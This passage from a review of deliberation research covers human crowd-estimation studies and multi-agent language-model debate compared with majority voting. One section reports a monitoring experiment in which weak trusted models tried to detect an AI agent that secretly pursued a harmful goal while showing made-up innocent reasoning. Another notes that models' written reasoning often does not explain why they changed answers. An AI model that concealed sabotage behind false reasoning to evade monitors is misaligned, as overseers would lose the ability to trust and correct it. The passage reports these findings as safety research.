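Groups of more than two can also gain from discussion. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues had found no reliable benefit from showing students one another's estimates. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, suspected that this was because numbers alone were not enough. Their participants estimated 16 quantities separately, discussed each one for 90 seconds in online chat groups of 8 to 10, and then estimated again privately. A control group made both estimates alone.

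In the chat groups, individuals' estimates became significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions. In the control group, they did not improve significantly on any. The following examples show the median error of individuals, with the chat figures coming from groups whose members earned money for their own accuracy:

| Question | Correct answer | Alone, first and second estimate | Chat, first and second estimate |
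|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US land in Texas | 7.08% | 6.9 → 7 points | 4.9 → 2.9 points |
| Share of Americans with a pet | 63% | 13 → 16 points | 23 → 25 points |
| Height of the tallest building | 2,723 ft | 1,770 → 1,673 ft | 1,723 → 1,148 ft |
| Circumference of the Earth | 24,901 miles | 24,977 → 24,975 miles | 20,500 → 7,099 miles |
| Population of London | 7.8 million | 4.8 → 4.8 million | 4.8 → 2.2 million |

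Some of the largest gains came on questions without an upper limit, which fits the results for pairs. Paying people for their group's accuracy instead of their own made little difference.

These figures measure the errors of individuals, which can shrink just because people move closer together. Gürçay and colleagues' own account of the process shows why this matters. They model a person's second estimate as

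second estimate = (c/n) × first estimate + ((n − c)/n) × group median

Here n is the size of the group and c is the number of members whom the person expects to be less accurate. Someone in a group of ten who expects to be more accurate than four others, and whose first estimate is 200 when the median is 300, moves to 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 300 = 260. Nobody in this model crosses the median. As with Delphi, the model can therefore explain why individuals improved and agreed more, but not why a group's median would improve, which requires some people to learn something new.

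Questions with provable answers show how this happens. Mercier and Claidière (2022) asked 33 groups, averaging 58 people, to think alone and then talk. *Social Influence vs Wise Crowds* (Haret, 2025) recounts one puzzle in which a sweet and a baguette together cost €1.10 and the baguette costs €1 more than the sweet. Many people answer that the sweet costs 10 cents, but the baguette would then cost €1.10 by itself, so the right answer is 5 cents.

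One person who sees the solution to a puzzle can convince everyone else, even when a vote on first answers might well have chosen a wrong answer. Discussion made the majority more accurate on such puzzles. It helped less on factual questions, such as the number of lifts in the Empire State Building, and had no effect on ethical questions about how much compensation someone should receive.

### Many small discussions

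In a single large discussion, one persuasive mistake can reach everyone. Navajas and colleagues (2018) avoided this by dividing a live crowd of 5,180 people into groups of five. Stafford describes the procedure in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*. Everyone first answered eight questions alone, including the height of the Eiffel Tower. The groups then discussed four of the questions for one minute each and recorded a joint answer to each. Afterward, everyone could privately revise their own answers.

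Averaging the groups' joint answers was considerably more accurate than averaging the first answers. The average of as few as four joint answers, from 20 people in total, was more accurate than the average of the whole crowd's first answers. Part of this advantage may come from discussion removing wild guesses, which distort an average. Taking the median of the first answers would also limit that distortion.

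Members of a group influenced one another but not other groups, so a mistake in one group could not spread to the others. The procedure therefore isolates individuals from one another before they talk, and groups from one another while they talk.

What people say during the discussion also matters. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes a later study of online chat rooms, in which groups did better when they broke the problem into parts than when they only combined their numbers. To estimate the number of goals at the 2010 football World Cup, one person might remember that there were 64 matches and another might suggest 2.5 goals per match. Multiplying gives 160, close to the true total of 145, even if both people's own guesses were poor. Averaging first answers cannot combine partial knowledge like this.

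### Evidence first or verdicts first

Participants in an isolated round usually give a verdict, which can make people less receptive to evidence. In the hidden-profile experiments reported in *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2010), people who learned one another's preferences before exchanging facts paid less attention to those facts and found the best option less often than people who received only the facts.

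Forming a judgment first can make people less accurate, even if nobody else sees that judgment. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) asked people to estimate the calories in various foods using other people's estimates. Some were told the name of the food, so they could form their own opinion first, while others saw only the estimates. Those who did not know the food were more accurate, because they had no opinion of their own to favour and weighed the estimates evenly.

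Not everyone in a group can work this way, since someone has to supply the opinions. But the result suggests having some people answer separately and someone who has not yet formed a view combine their answers.

Committing to a judgment before discussion can also help a correct person hold out against the group, even though it can stop a mistaken person from listening. In a 1955 variation on Asch's line experiment, Deutsch and Gerard found that people who wrote down their own judgment before hearing the others conformed much less to a wrong majority. But research on juries suggests that early commitment can make discussion less thorough. Hastie, Penrod and Pennington (1983) observed that mock juries that began with a vote discussed the evidence less thoroughly than those that began with the evidence. The juries chose their own approach, however, so other differences between them may explain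 part of the result.

Before reaching a verdict, participants can each work alone to list the relevant facts, including those that count against their preferred option. The organiser then merges the lists, and everyone reads the result before making a private judgment and then discussing it. Merging is essential because it removes duplicates. In the example with X, Y and Z, the three lists contain nine mentions of facts for A and twelve for B, so counting mentions would still favour B. Removing the duplicates leaves seven facts for A and four for B.

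An organiser who also wants a record of first verdicts can collect them privately and reveal them only after the group has shared its evidence. With people, this still risks the attachment to one's own view that Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel found. With language models, the organiser could take the first verdict from one run and start the discussion with a fresh run that has the same evidence but not the verdict. If every participant already has all the evidence, as when three models read the same program, there is less reason to delay the verdicts.

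### Three models in a chat room

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, adapted the procedure from the human studies for three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each model first answered alone and wrote a short justification. The three then tried to agree in a simulated chat room, where each posted one message per round, in random order, for up to ten rounds. Most messages were meant to be about seven words long. In three of the four tasks, each model then read the conversation and gave a private revised answer.

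Each model knew its own first answer, but the others learned it only if that model mentioned it. In most multi-agent debates, models see one another's first answers automatically.

The tasks were to estimate the number of plastic discs in a photographed jar, to judge whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper, to detect sabotage by an AI agent, and to forecast results at the 2026 World Cup. The table compares each group's agreed answer with the average of its three initial answers. The effect size is the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of the improvements.

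| Task | Effect size, mixed panel | Panels of one model | Best single model compared with mixed panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discs in a jar | 0.40 | No gain | Gemini significantly better |
| Conference papers | 0.25 | No gain | Claude significantly better |
| Sabotage by an agent | 0.30 | Not tested | Claude slightly better, not significant |
| World Cup results | 0.29 | Not tested | Gemini significantly better |

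Mixed panels improved on their own average in all four tasks, but the gains were modest. With the discs, the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale fell from 0.195 to 0.164, which means the panels went from being off by a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.5. Some of the paper's p-values are as small as 10⁻⁸³, but they come from comparing thousands of random subsamples of the same answers, so they are little evidence of how reliable the effect is. The paired comparisons in the table are more informative.

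The disc task also had a condition in which the models saw one another's numbers and revised their own without talking. This improved their estimates, but discussion improved them more. The models therefore gained something from discussion beyond what they got from seeing the numbers, as Gürçay and colleagues suspected people do.

Three copies of one model had as many turns to reconsider as the mixed panels, but they did not improve on the average of their first answers. Extra computation alone is therefore unlikely to explain the mixed panels' gains. A stricter test would have three different models reconsider their answers without discussion. The result for copies fits the earlier finding that repeated runs of one model share most of their errors, which leaves few errors that one copy could correct for another.

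The sabotage task is the closest to a practical use in AI safety, where developers want weak but trusted models to monitor a stronger one. The panels read 50 records of an agent doing office work. In half of them, the agent secretly pursued a harmful goal and displayed made-up innocent reasoning. Discussion made the suspicion scores more accurate in 19 of those 25 cases.

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tested the improvement only on cases that contained sabotage, where any general rise in suspicion would count as better accuracy. However, the highest average score for a harmless record was 2.7 out of 10 before discussion and 2.8 after, so there is little sign that the panels just became more suspicious of everything.

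With the discs, the answers revised privately at the end were at least as accurate as the group's agreed answer for all 14 pictures. But private revision did not restore much independence. In the sabotage task, 417 of 447 revised scores were identical to the group's agreed score, so counting them as separate votes would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

The best single model beat the mixed panel in three of the four tasks, which weakens the practical case for deliberation. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues reply that nobody could have known in advance which model to choose. Gemini was the best at estimating discs and forecasting football, but the worst at detecting sabotage. A mixed panel is therefore a reasonable choice for an unfamiliar task. If past cases with known answers are available, it makes sense to test the models on them first, because a single good model may be cheaper and more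 accurate.

Every group in the study began with separate answers, so the results support discussion after an isolated round but cannot show what would have happened if the models had talked from the start. Testing that would require a fourth type of panel, in which the same three models start in the chat room without answering first. The models were also small, and the effect might differ among the strongest ones.

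### Forecasting events after discussion

Forecasts are a useful test because the models cannot have memorised the outcome of a future event. The panels forecast the winners of 12 World Cup groups and 32 knockout matches before the relevant games. The average of the panels' agreed forecasts was more accurate than the average of the separate forecasts for 31 of the 44 events.

The panels' forecasts were also statistically indistinguishable from the prices on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. This is weak evidence for discussion, because the separate forecasts were not significantly worse than the market either, and neither were Gemini's alone. Forty-four events, 35 of which the favourite won, are too few to distinguish reliably between good forecasters. The panels' result is still impressive in one respect, since the market reflected current injuries and form, while the models had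 no internet access and training data at least a year old.

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* used more questions and stronger models. When different models had the same information, log loss fell by 4% after discussion, from 0.501 to 0.481. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. The fall is equivalent to raising that probability from about 60.6% to 61.8%, a small gain for an extra round of reading and revising.

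When each model received different background information, the average improvement was almost the same, at 0.022, but it varied so much between questions that it was not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence against the idea that discussion helps by pooling facts, because the background information did not measurably improve even the separate forecasts, so the models had little of value to pool. A fair test would take facts that make a forecaster more accurate when it works alone and divide them among the models, as Stasser and Titus did with information about their candidates.

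## Whether multi-round model debate beats a vote on first answers

In the most common form of multi-agent debate, the models first answer without seeing each other's answers. Later rounds are therefore worth running only if they produce better answers than both a vote on the first answers and letting each model reconsider alone.

### The standard procedure

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced the procedure that most later studies follow:

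1. Several copies of a model answer the question separately and explain their reasoning.
2. A program shows each copy the other copies' full responses and asks for an updated answer.
3. The program repeats step 2 with the latest responses, usually for a fixed number of rounds.
4. If the copies still disagree at the end, the most common answer usually wins.

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, found that researchers had settled on this kind of design by convention rather than by systematic comparison.

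Du and colleagues mainly tested debates between three copies of a ChatGPT model over two rounds. On arithmetic problems, debate was right 81.8% of the time, compared with 69.0% for a vote of three and 72.1% for one copy that reviewed its own answer. On grade-school maths, the figures were 85.0%, 81.0% and 75.0%, and the gap between debate and the vote was within the margin of error. In some cases, the group reached the right answer even though every copy was wrong at first. But the debates generated at least twice as many answers as the votes.

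*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) compared several debate systems with simpler methods on seven sets of questions, using GPT-3.5. Du and colleagues' procedure, even at its best settings, did not consistently beat self-consistency, a vote on several separate answers from one model. It won by 64% to 60% on medical exam questions, lost by 73% to 78% on another medical set, and tied on counter-intuitive arithmetic. Adjusting how readily the agents agreed could lift debate above every method without debate in the study, but the best settings differed between datasets.

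### Why debate may leave accuracy unchanged

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, give a theoretical reason why discussion might add nothing. In their model, an agent's belief works like an urn of balls, each labelled with a possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random, so its chance of being right equals the share of balls with the right label. After each round, the agent adds one ball for every answer it has seen, including its own.

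Suppose an agent's urn holds A balls, a share p of which are right, and the agent sees n answers. If the agents who gave those answers also have an average chance p of being right, about pn of the new balls will be right. The agent's expected chance of being right in the next round is then

(pA + pn) / (A + n) = p

so it does not change. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. Some debates move towards the truth and others away from it, but the two balance out on average.

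For example, suppose three identical agents each start with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. All three see all three first answers:

| Right answers among the three | Probability | Each agent's new chance of being right | Chance that a new vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 37.5% | 31.6% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 62.5% | 68.4% |
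| 3 | 21.6% | 75.0% | 84.4% |
| Average | – | 60.0% | 64.2% |

Individual accuracy stays at 60%, but the vote becomes slightly less accurate. A vote on the first answers would be right 64.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% after one exchange and 63.9% after two. The agents have all added the same balls, so they tend to be right or wrong together, and a vote corrects fewer of their errors.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that every answer an agent sees counts equally, whatever the reasoning behind it, so an agent in this model can never recognise a sound proof or spot an arithmetic slip. The second is that the agents it reads are, on average, exactly as likely to be right as it is. This holds for identical copies that all read one another, but it can fail when a weak model reads a strong one or when each agent sees only part of the group. Even with different agents, the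 group's overall belief follows a martingale if everyone reads everyone and all the urns hold the same number of balls.

### Votes and debates on benchmarks

Choi and colleagues also compared votes and debates among five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, the vote on first answers averaged 76.9% and the best version of debate 73.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%.

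With Qwen, the vote's lead came entirely from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. With Llama, the vote stayed about two points ahead even without arithmetic. In another test, with three copies of GPT-4, the two methods never differed by more than two points. The evidence that debate does no better than a vote is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does worse.

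As the theory predicts, the average accuracy of individual agents barely changed from round to round on most tasks, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over five rounds. The round-by-round figures may also omit the largest change. They begin at 54.0% on arithmetic and 77.4% on grade-school maths, whereas single copies of Qwen averaged 81.4% and 87.1%. This gap suggests that the figures begin after the first exchange. If so, that exchange lowered accuracy considerably, and accuracy then levelled off.

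Some of the early enthusiasm for debate may have come from a measurement problem. The program that scores each model's text may mark a right answer wrong because it fails to extract it. When Choi and colleagues told their agents to put the answer in a fixed format, the vote beat debate on grade-school maths by 94.0% to 88.7%. When they extracted answers with Du and colleagues' method instead, debate won by 75.3% to 67.0%.

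### Theories in which debate helps

Debate can improve accuracy if right answers have more influence than wrong ones. In the urn example, suppose agents sometimes recognise good reasoning, so that a right answer adds two balls and a wrong one still adds one. After a single exchange, each agent's average chance of being right rises from 60% to 66.3%, and a new vote is right 72.4% of the time, compared with 64.8% for a vote on the first answers.

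*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) bases its theory on an assumption of this kind. In its model, each response reflects some interpretation of the task, and agents infer the correct interpretation from the responses they read. A response counts for more if it is much more likely under one interpretation than under the others.

Suppose a right and a wrong interpretation seem equally plausible at first. Two responses are each 1.5 times as likely under the wrong interpretation, and a third is ten times as likely under the right one. A count of the responses favours the wrong interpretation by two to one, but an agent that weighs them by these likelihoods reaches odds of 10/(1.5 × 1.5), or about 4.4 to 1, in favour of the right one.

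Hu and colleagues assume that at least one first response fits the true interpretation better than it fits any other. They prove that such a response raises expected accuracy in the next round, and conclude that debate beats a vote on the first answers. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) find this theory compatible with that of Choi and colleagues because the two describe different groups. Choi and colleagues' theory covers groups in which no answer carries special weight, while Hu and colleagues' covers groups in which someone has given a recognisably good answer.

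However, the conclusion about the vote does not follow from the proof. It assumes that the first vote is at most slightly more accurate than the average agent, but Condorcet's theorem shows that a majority of independent voters can be much more accurate than its average member. The argument can therefore support a rise in individual accuracy, but the first vote may already be more accurate than the individual agents are after debate.

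Hu and colleagues used seven copies of a model as judges, for example to decide which of two responses was better, with up to ten rounds of debate. Across 22 combinations of model and benchmark, debate scored higher than a vote on their first answers in 15, lower in six and the same in one. Most of the differences were within the margin of error. The strongest model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored higher with debate on all six of its benchmarks, by 2.1 points on average. The largest change in either direction was a loss of 7.8 points, for Llama on questions about sport. The experiments had no control in which judges reconsidered their answers without debating, so reconsidering alone may explain Gemini's gains.

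Other work also changes this assumption. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected accuracy rises if agents give more weight to confident answers and more confident answers are more likely to be right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains models to judge the debate for themselves, and proves a similar result when their own judgment favours the correct answer. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), real debates sometimes departed from the neutral pattern, and the gains appeared to depend on the supply of correct first answers.

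How agents treat disagreement may also matter. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue that agents seeking consensus discard useful disagreements too early. With pairs of different models, their collaborative protocol detected errors better than earlier debate protocols. This does not show that the protocol would beat a vote, although discussion has also improved on separate answers in other mixed panels.

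Choi and colleagues tested how much a signal of correctness would help debate. When a program that knew the right answers stopped agents from abandoning them, Qwen's average rose to as much as 83.6%. They then used the majority answer in place of the known right answers, for example by having agents keep any answer that matched it. This did better than ordinary debate, but its best average, 76.3%, was still just below the plain vote's.

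### Separating discussion from second thoughts

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test of what discussion itself adds. Five copies of GPT-4o separately answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. They disagreed on 1,048 questions, 1,040 of which had complete data, giving 5,200 individual answers to follow up.

Each copy then reconsidered its first answer under three conditions, in separate runs. It saw nothing from its peers in the reflection control, only their answers in the second condition, and their answers and reasoning in the third. Since every run started from the same first answer, the researchers could compare each copy's responses across conditions.

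Under reflection, 37% of the answers changed without influence from peers. Of the 2,436 answers that changed when copies saw only their peers' answers, 55% also changed under reflection, though not always to the same answer.

Hao and colleagues therefore measured conformity among the 3,277 answers that had stayed the same under reflection. Of these, 960 (29.3%) switched to a peer's answer when the copy saw the peers' answers. Of those switches, 349 were from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong and 316 from one wrong answer to another. Another 487 answers switched only when the copy also saw the reasoning, and slightly more of these went from right to wrong (166) than from wrong to right (146).

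The 37% figure is specific to this model and to questions on which its copies disagreed. On the same benchmark, reflection changed 12% of disputed answers for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus. The prompt's wording also affects the rate. On another benchmark, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. Because the control was a single run, some answers counted as conformity may have changed by chance.

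The effects on accuracy were as follows. The majority figures cover all 4,900 questions, including those that needed no second round:

| Procedure | Individual accuracy on disputed questions | Majority accuracy on all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | – | 75.13% | 700 |
| Vote on five first answers | 36.9% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Reflection, then vote | 42.2% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
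| Peers' answers, then vote | 44.5% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning, then vote | 45.9% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Full debate reached the same majority accuracy as reflection but used 57% more tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, which determine most of the cost. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −0.59 to +0.59 points, so any advantage for debate in this setting is small.

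Even reflection's gain over the first vote may have little to do with careful reconsideration. The disputed questions exclude those that every copy got right, so they include some that the model usually answers correctly but missed once or twice. A fresh set of answers might do better on these by chance. This would not affect the comparison between reflection and debate, which used the same questions. Collecting five new separate answers to each disputed question could serve as a further control.

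### How individual gains disappear in the vote

Full debate produced about 190 more right individual answers than reflection did, yet it did not improve the vote. An extra right answer helps the group only if it changes which answer wins. Suppose five agents answer three yes-or-no questions:

| Question | Right answers after reflection | Right answers after debate | Effect on the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
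| 1 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Still right |
| 2 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Becomes right |
| 3 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | Becomes wrong |
| Total | 8 of 15 | 10 of 15 | Two right votes in both cases |

Debate adds two right answers, but the majority was already right, so the result of the vote does not change. In the larger experiment, full debate also produced no more correct majorities than reflection, because it corrected the majority on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107.

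The copies did favour right answers to some extent. When a right answer was available, and after adjusting for how many peers supported a copy's own answer, 33% of copies with a wrong answer switched to the right one after seeing their peers' answers, while 24% of those with a right answer switched to a wrong one. This contradicts the assumption that right and wrong answers have equal influence. But copies often had no right answer to adopt. Of the wrong answers that they kept after reflection, 49% had no correct peer and only 11% faced a majority of correct peers.

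A lone correct peer also had little influence. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues chose the peer answers themselves and showed them to copies that had started out wrong. When none of the four peers was correct, 5.6% of the copies ended up right. This rose to 14.0% with one correct peer and three that shared a wrong answer, 61.2% with two correct peers, and 89.2% with three. Discussion therefore helped most when the right answer already had substantial support, which is also when a vote is most likely to be right without discussion.

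Hao and colleagues tested a way to prevent harmful switches. They trained a statistical model to predict which copies would adopt a peer's answer, using only information from before the exchange, and then instructed the 20% most likely to switch in a way that encouraged independence. In that group, harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points, but helpful ones fell by 2.1 points, and accuracy did not measurably change. The model could identify copies that were likely to switch, but not whether switching would help.

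When the researchers used the answer key to select only copies that had started out right, the same kind of instruction raised accuracy by 14.6 points in the group most at risk. Without an answer key, the organiser needs another way to tell which answers to protect, such as a program that checks a calculation or runs a piece of code. But the organiser can also apply such a check directly to the first answers, so the debate has to add something the check cannot.

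All of this evidence comes from one exchange among copies of an older model, so it does not rule out larger gains with different models, more rounds or open-ended tasks.

### Debating only some questions

Hao and colleagues' token counts already include a large saving, because only the disputed questions went to a second round. The average cost per question is

first answers + share of questions in dispute × cost of a second round

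The first answers used 3,500 tokens per question, and about 21% of the questions were in dispute. Full debate averaged 7,019 tokens per question, so each debate must have used about 16,600. Debating every question would have taken about 20,100 tokens per question, nearly three times that average.

Reflection used only about 4,600 tokens per disputed question. With either method, the majority got 55 more answers right than in the first vote, so each extra right answer took about 86,000 tokens with reflection and 313,000 with full debate. On these figures, the sensible default is to vote first and then have each model reconsider the disputed questions on its own.

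A procedure that reopens only disputed questions cannot correct those on which every copy makes the same mistake. The paper's counts imply that all five copies gave the same wrong answer to roughly 560 questions, nearly half of those the first vote got wrong.

Starting with one model and calling on others only when it seems unsure takes even less compute. According to *iMAD* (2025), most debate systems use three to five times as many tokens as a single agent, often on questions the agent already answered correctly. Debate can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *iMAD* therefore prompts the single agent for a response that includes clues about whether a debate would help, and starts one only if it seems worthwhile.

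Yoa and colleagues measure an agent's confidence by the probabilities it assigns to the tokens of its answer. If any token has a low probability, or if the agent's probabilities are spread over many alternatives, a second agent challenges the answer and the first one revises it. If the first agent is still unsure, another agent offers support, and an expert agent may follow. The process stops as soon as the first agent is confident enough.

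The results for 500 competition maths problems were as follows:

| Method | Gemini 2.0 Flash, accuracy | Tokens per question | GPT-4.1-mini, accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 80.0% | 700 | 73.0% | 1,000 |
| Vote of seven | 86.4% | 5,200 | 73.8% | 7,300 |
| Debate among three | 74.8% | 11,800 | 73.8% | 16,100 |
| Selective discussion | 87.2% | 1,100 | 74.2% | 1,800 |

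Selective discussion matched the vote's accuracy at about a quarter of the cost or less. It answered four more questions correctly with Gemini and two more with GPT-4.1-mini, but these differences are too small to show that it is more accurate. With Gemini, ordinary debate did worse than a single answer.

Yoa and colleagues also prove that selective discussion improves on a single answer, but they assume that consulted agents often supply a good response, that the first agent benefits from it, and that discussion does no harm otherwise. Their experiment doesn't show whether the other agents were necessary, because it had no condition in which an unsure model tried again alone. Hao and colleagues' results suggest that retrying alone could achieve much of the gain.

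Confidence, like agreement, fails to flag some wrong answers. Across both models, answers whose least likely token had a probability of at least 0.99 were right 85.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% when that probability was below 0.5. Low confidence is therefore a useful reason to recheck an answer, but about one in seven of the most confident answers was wrong, and a check triggered by low confidence would normally miss those errors.

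Hu and colleagues propose a rule for when to stop a debate. After each round, they estimate how accuracy is distributed among the judges and compare that distribution with the previous round's. The debate ends once the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions stays below 0.05 for two rounds in a row. Debates stopped after two to eight rounds instead of ten, and accuracy fell by at most about one point.

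As described, the stopping rule counts how many judges are correct, so it needs questions with known answers. A user could still run it on such questions to choose a number of rounds for new ones. As with Delphi, though, a stable result may be inaccurate. On one benchmark, most groups of seven judges soon became unanimous, some with every judge right and others with every judge wrong, and the rule stops the debate in either case.

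## How models' answers come to depend on one another

When three models start with different answers and finish with the same one, the final count does not show whether two of them recognised a better argument or just copied the third. Batra and colleagues studied how this agreement forms by tracing the effect of individual messages on individual answers, then following groups over many rounds. They used three small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and each group contained three copies of one model.

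Their 2,400 questions cover knowledge and reasoning, moral judgment, and whether to comply with risky requests. Only 1,700 have a reference answer. On the other 700, a changed answer can show that a model was influenced, but not whether its answer improved. In the reflection control, each copy saw its own previous response but not its peers' responses.

### Changing an answer before reasoning about it

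Debate prompts usually ask a model to examine the other solutions, explain its reasoning and then answer. Batra and colleagues tested whether the new answer depends on that reasoning. They stopped the model after it had read its peers' responses but before it had written anything, and forced it to choose an option. Then they looked at the cases in which the model, when allowed to finish, had changed its answer. The table shows how often the forced choice already matched the new answer:

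| Model | Changes after reading peers | Changes under reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In about half to two-thirds of the cases where a model changed its answer after a debate message, it would have given the same new answer without writing any reasoning. Reasoning also seldom led a model to keep its answer when it would otherwise have switched to a peer's. When models kept their answer, it matched the one they gave when forced to choose without reasoning 97–99% of the time.

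The gap between debate and reflection is harder to interpret. When Batra and colleagues inserted reasoning that Qwen had written for a different question before the forced choice, the gap shrank from 43 points to 4.6. Most of the change came from the reflection condition, where the match rate rose from 22.3% to 48.0%, while the debate rate fell less, to 52.6%. A model forced to answer right after reading its own previous response may tend to repeat it, and unrelated text may weaken that tendency. If so, the low reflection figures are partly due to repetition, and the gap overstates the effect of peers.

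Even so, the debate figures are a reason not to rely on transcripts, because a model may write that it compared the solutions and found a mistake in its own when it would have switched without comparing them.

### Which parts of a message have influence

Batra and colleagues tested which parts of a peer's message change a model's answer by measuring the odds that the model would prefer the peer's answer to its own earlier one. For Qwen, seeing only the peer's final answer multiplied those odds by about 1.8. Seeing only the reasoning, without the line that stated the answer, multiplied them by 3.7, and seeing the full message multiplied them by 7.0. On the paper's logarithmic scale, reasoning accounts for 69% of the combined effect of the two parts for Qwen and 60% for Gemma.

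These shares suggest that a model's revised answer depends more on the reasoning it reads than on the reasoning it then writes. They probably overstate the effect of the argument itself, because reasoning usually makes clear which answer it supports. They don't show that the models can distinguish good reasoning from bad.

A peer's influence also depends on how it is described. A strong track record greatly increased that influence, as noted earlier, but job titles had less effect. Calling the peer a tenured professor rather than a member of the public multiplied the odds by 1.08 for Qwen, 1.01 for Llama and 2.2 for Gemma. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. Telling the agents in a debate which of them has done well in the past therefore gives that agent extra influence, whether or not the claim is true.

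Models also give extra weight to their own words. When Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on two responses, so that a peer's text appeared as the model's own previous answer, the model's odds of preferring that text rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7. Moving the text elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect. A model's earlier answer therefore limits its peers' influence partly because the prompt labels that answer as the model's own.

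### From three opinions to one

Batra and colleagues then compared group decisions after three rounds:

| Measure | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of debate compared with the first vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points (inconclusive) | +1.2 points |
| Unanimous errors compared with reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
| Unanimous groups that kept the first majority's answer, after a 2–1 split | 76% | 73% | 83% |

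The accuracy comparison covers only questions on which the program could read every answer. Including the rest would have raised debate's advantage to about three points, because most of the unreadable answers came in the first round and counted as wrong. Qwen gained mainly in one category, reasoning within academic subjects, where debate beat the vote by 15 points. In the other categories, debate matched the vote or did worse.

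Accuracy and unanimous errors can rise together because debate makes groups more unanimous, whether they are right or wrong. Suppose three copies of a model split 2–1 on 100 questions, and the majority is right on 60 of them. If discussion turns every split into a 3–0 vote for the majority's answer, accuracy stays at 60%, but unanimous errors rise from 0 to 40.

The experiment came fairly close to this pattern. Groups that began with a 2–1 split became unanimous 2.1 to 2.7 times as often under debate as under reflection, usually on the initial majority's answer. When that majority was wrong, all three copies ended up agreeing on its answer 76% of the time under debate for both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama under reflection.

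Batra and colleagues also ran some debates for twelve rounds. On questions the copies had initially disputed, three debating copies ended up equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for three copies that only reflected. By then, 94–99% of the debating groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the reflection groups.

Selecting only disputed questions makes the copies look more independent than they are, because it excludes the questions on which they all made the same mistake from the start. On all questions with reference answers, the copies amounted to 1.07 effective voters after three rounds of debate, compared with 1.27 to 1.62 after three rounds of reflection. Copies of one model therefore had little independence even without debate, and debate removed most of it.

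A group with few effective voters can still be accurate, since three models that have all accepted a sound proof also count as one voter. But disagreement no longer works as a warning of possible errors. After twelve rounds on a set of 600 questions, Qwen's copies still disagreed on 16.4% of them with reflection, but on only 0.7% with debate. An organiser who sends disputed questions to a human expert would send about 98 after reflection and four after debate. Yet unanimous errors were more common after debate, at 13.7% of the questions with reference answers, compared with 8.8% after reflection.

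All of this evidence comes from panels made up of copies of one small model, where each copy reads what all the others write. Stronger models may be better at rejecting bad arguments, and panels of different models may start with more independent answers.

### Stated answers and internal signals

A model that joins the majority may still carry information that points to its original answer. Ni and Zou (2026) tested this in *Silent Dissent* with questions that require an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name Madrid as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model has to identify Spain, which neither the question nor the answer mentions. After the model answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model then answered again.

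Just before the second answer, Ni and Zou used a technique called the Jacobian lens to translate the model's internal activity into words. They checked how often the original intermediate step, here Spain, ranked among the top 100 words or word fragments in the model's vocabulary, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated entity. A score of 0 means that the original step appeared no more often than the unrelated one. They also repeated the test with the model's first answer hidden from it. The scores below cover only models that gave in:

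| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Score, visible | Score, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

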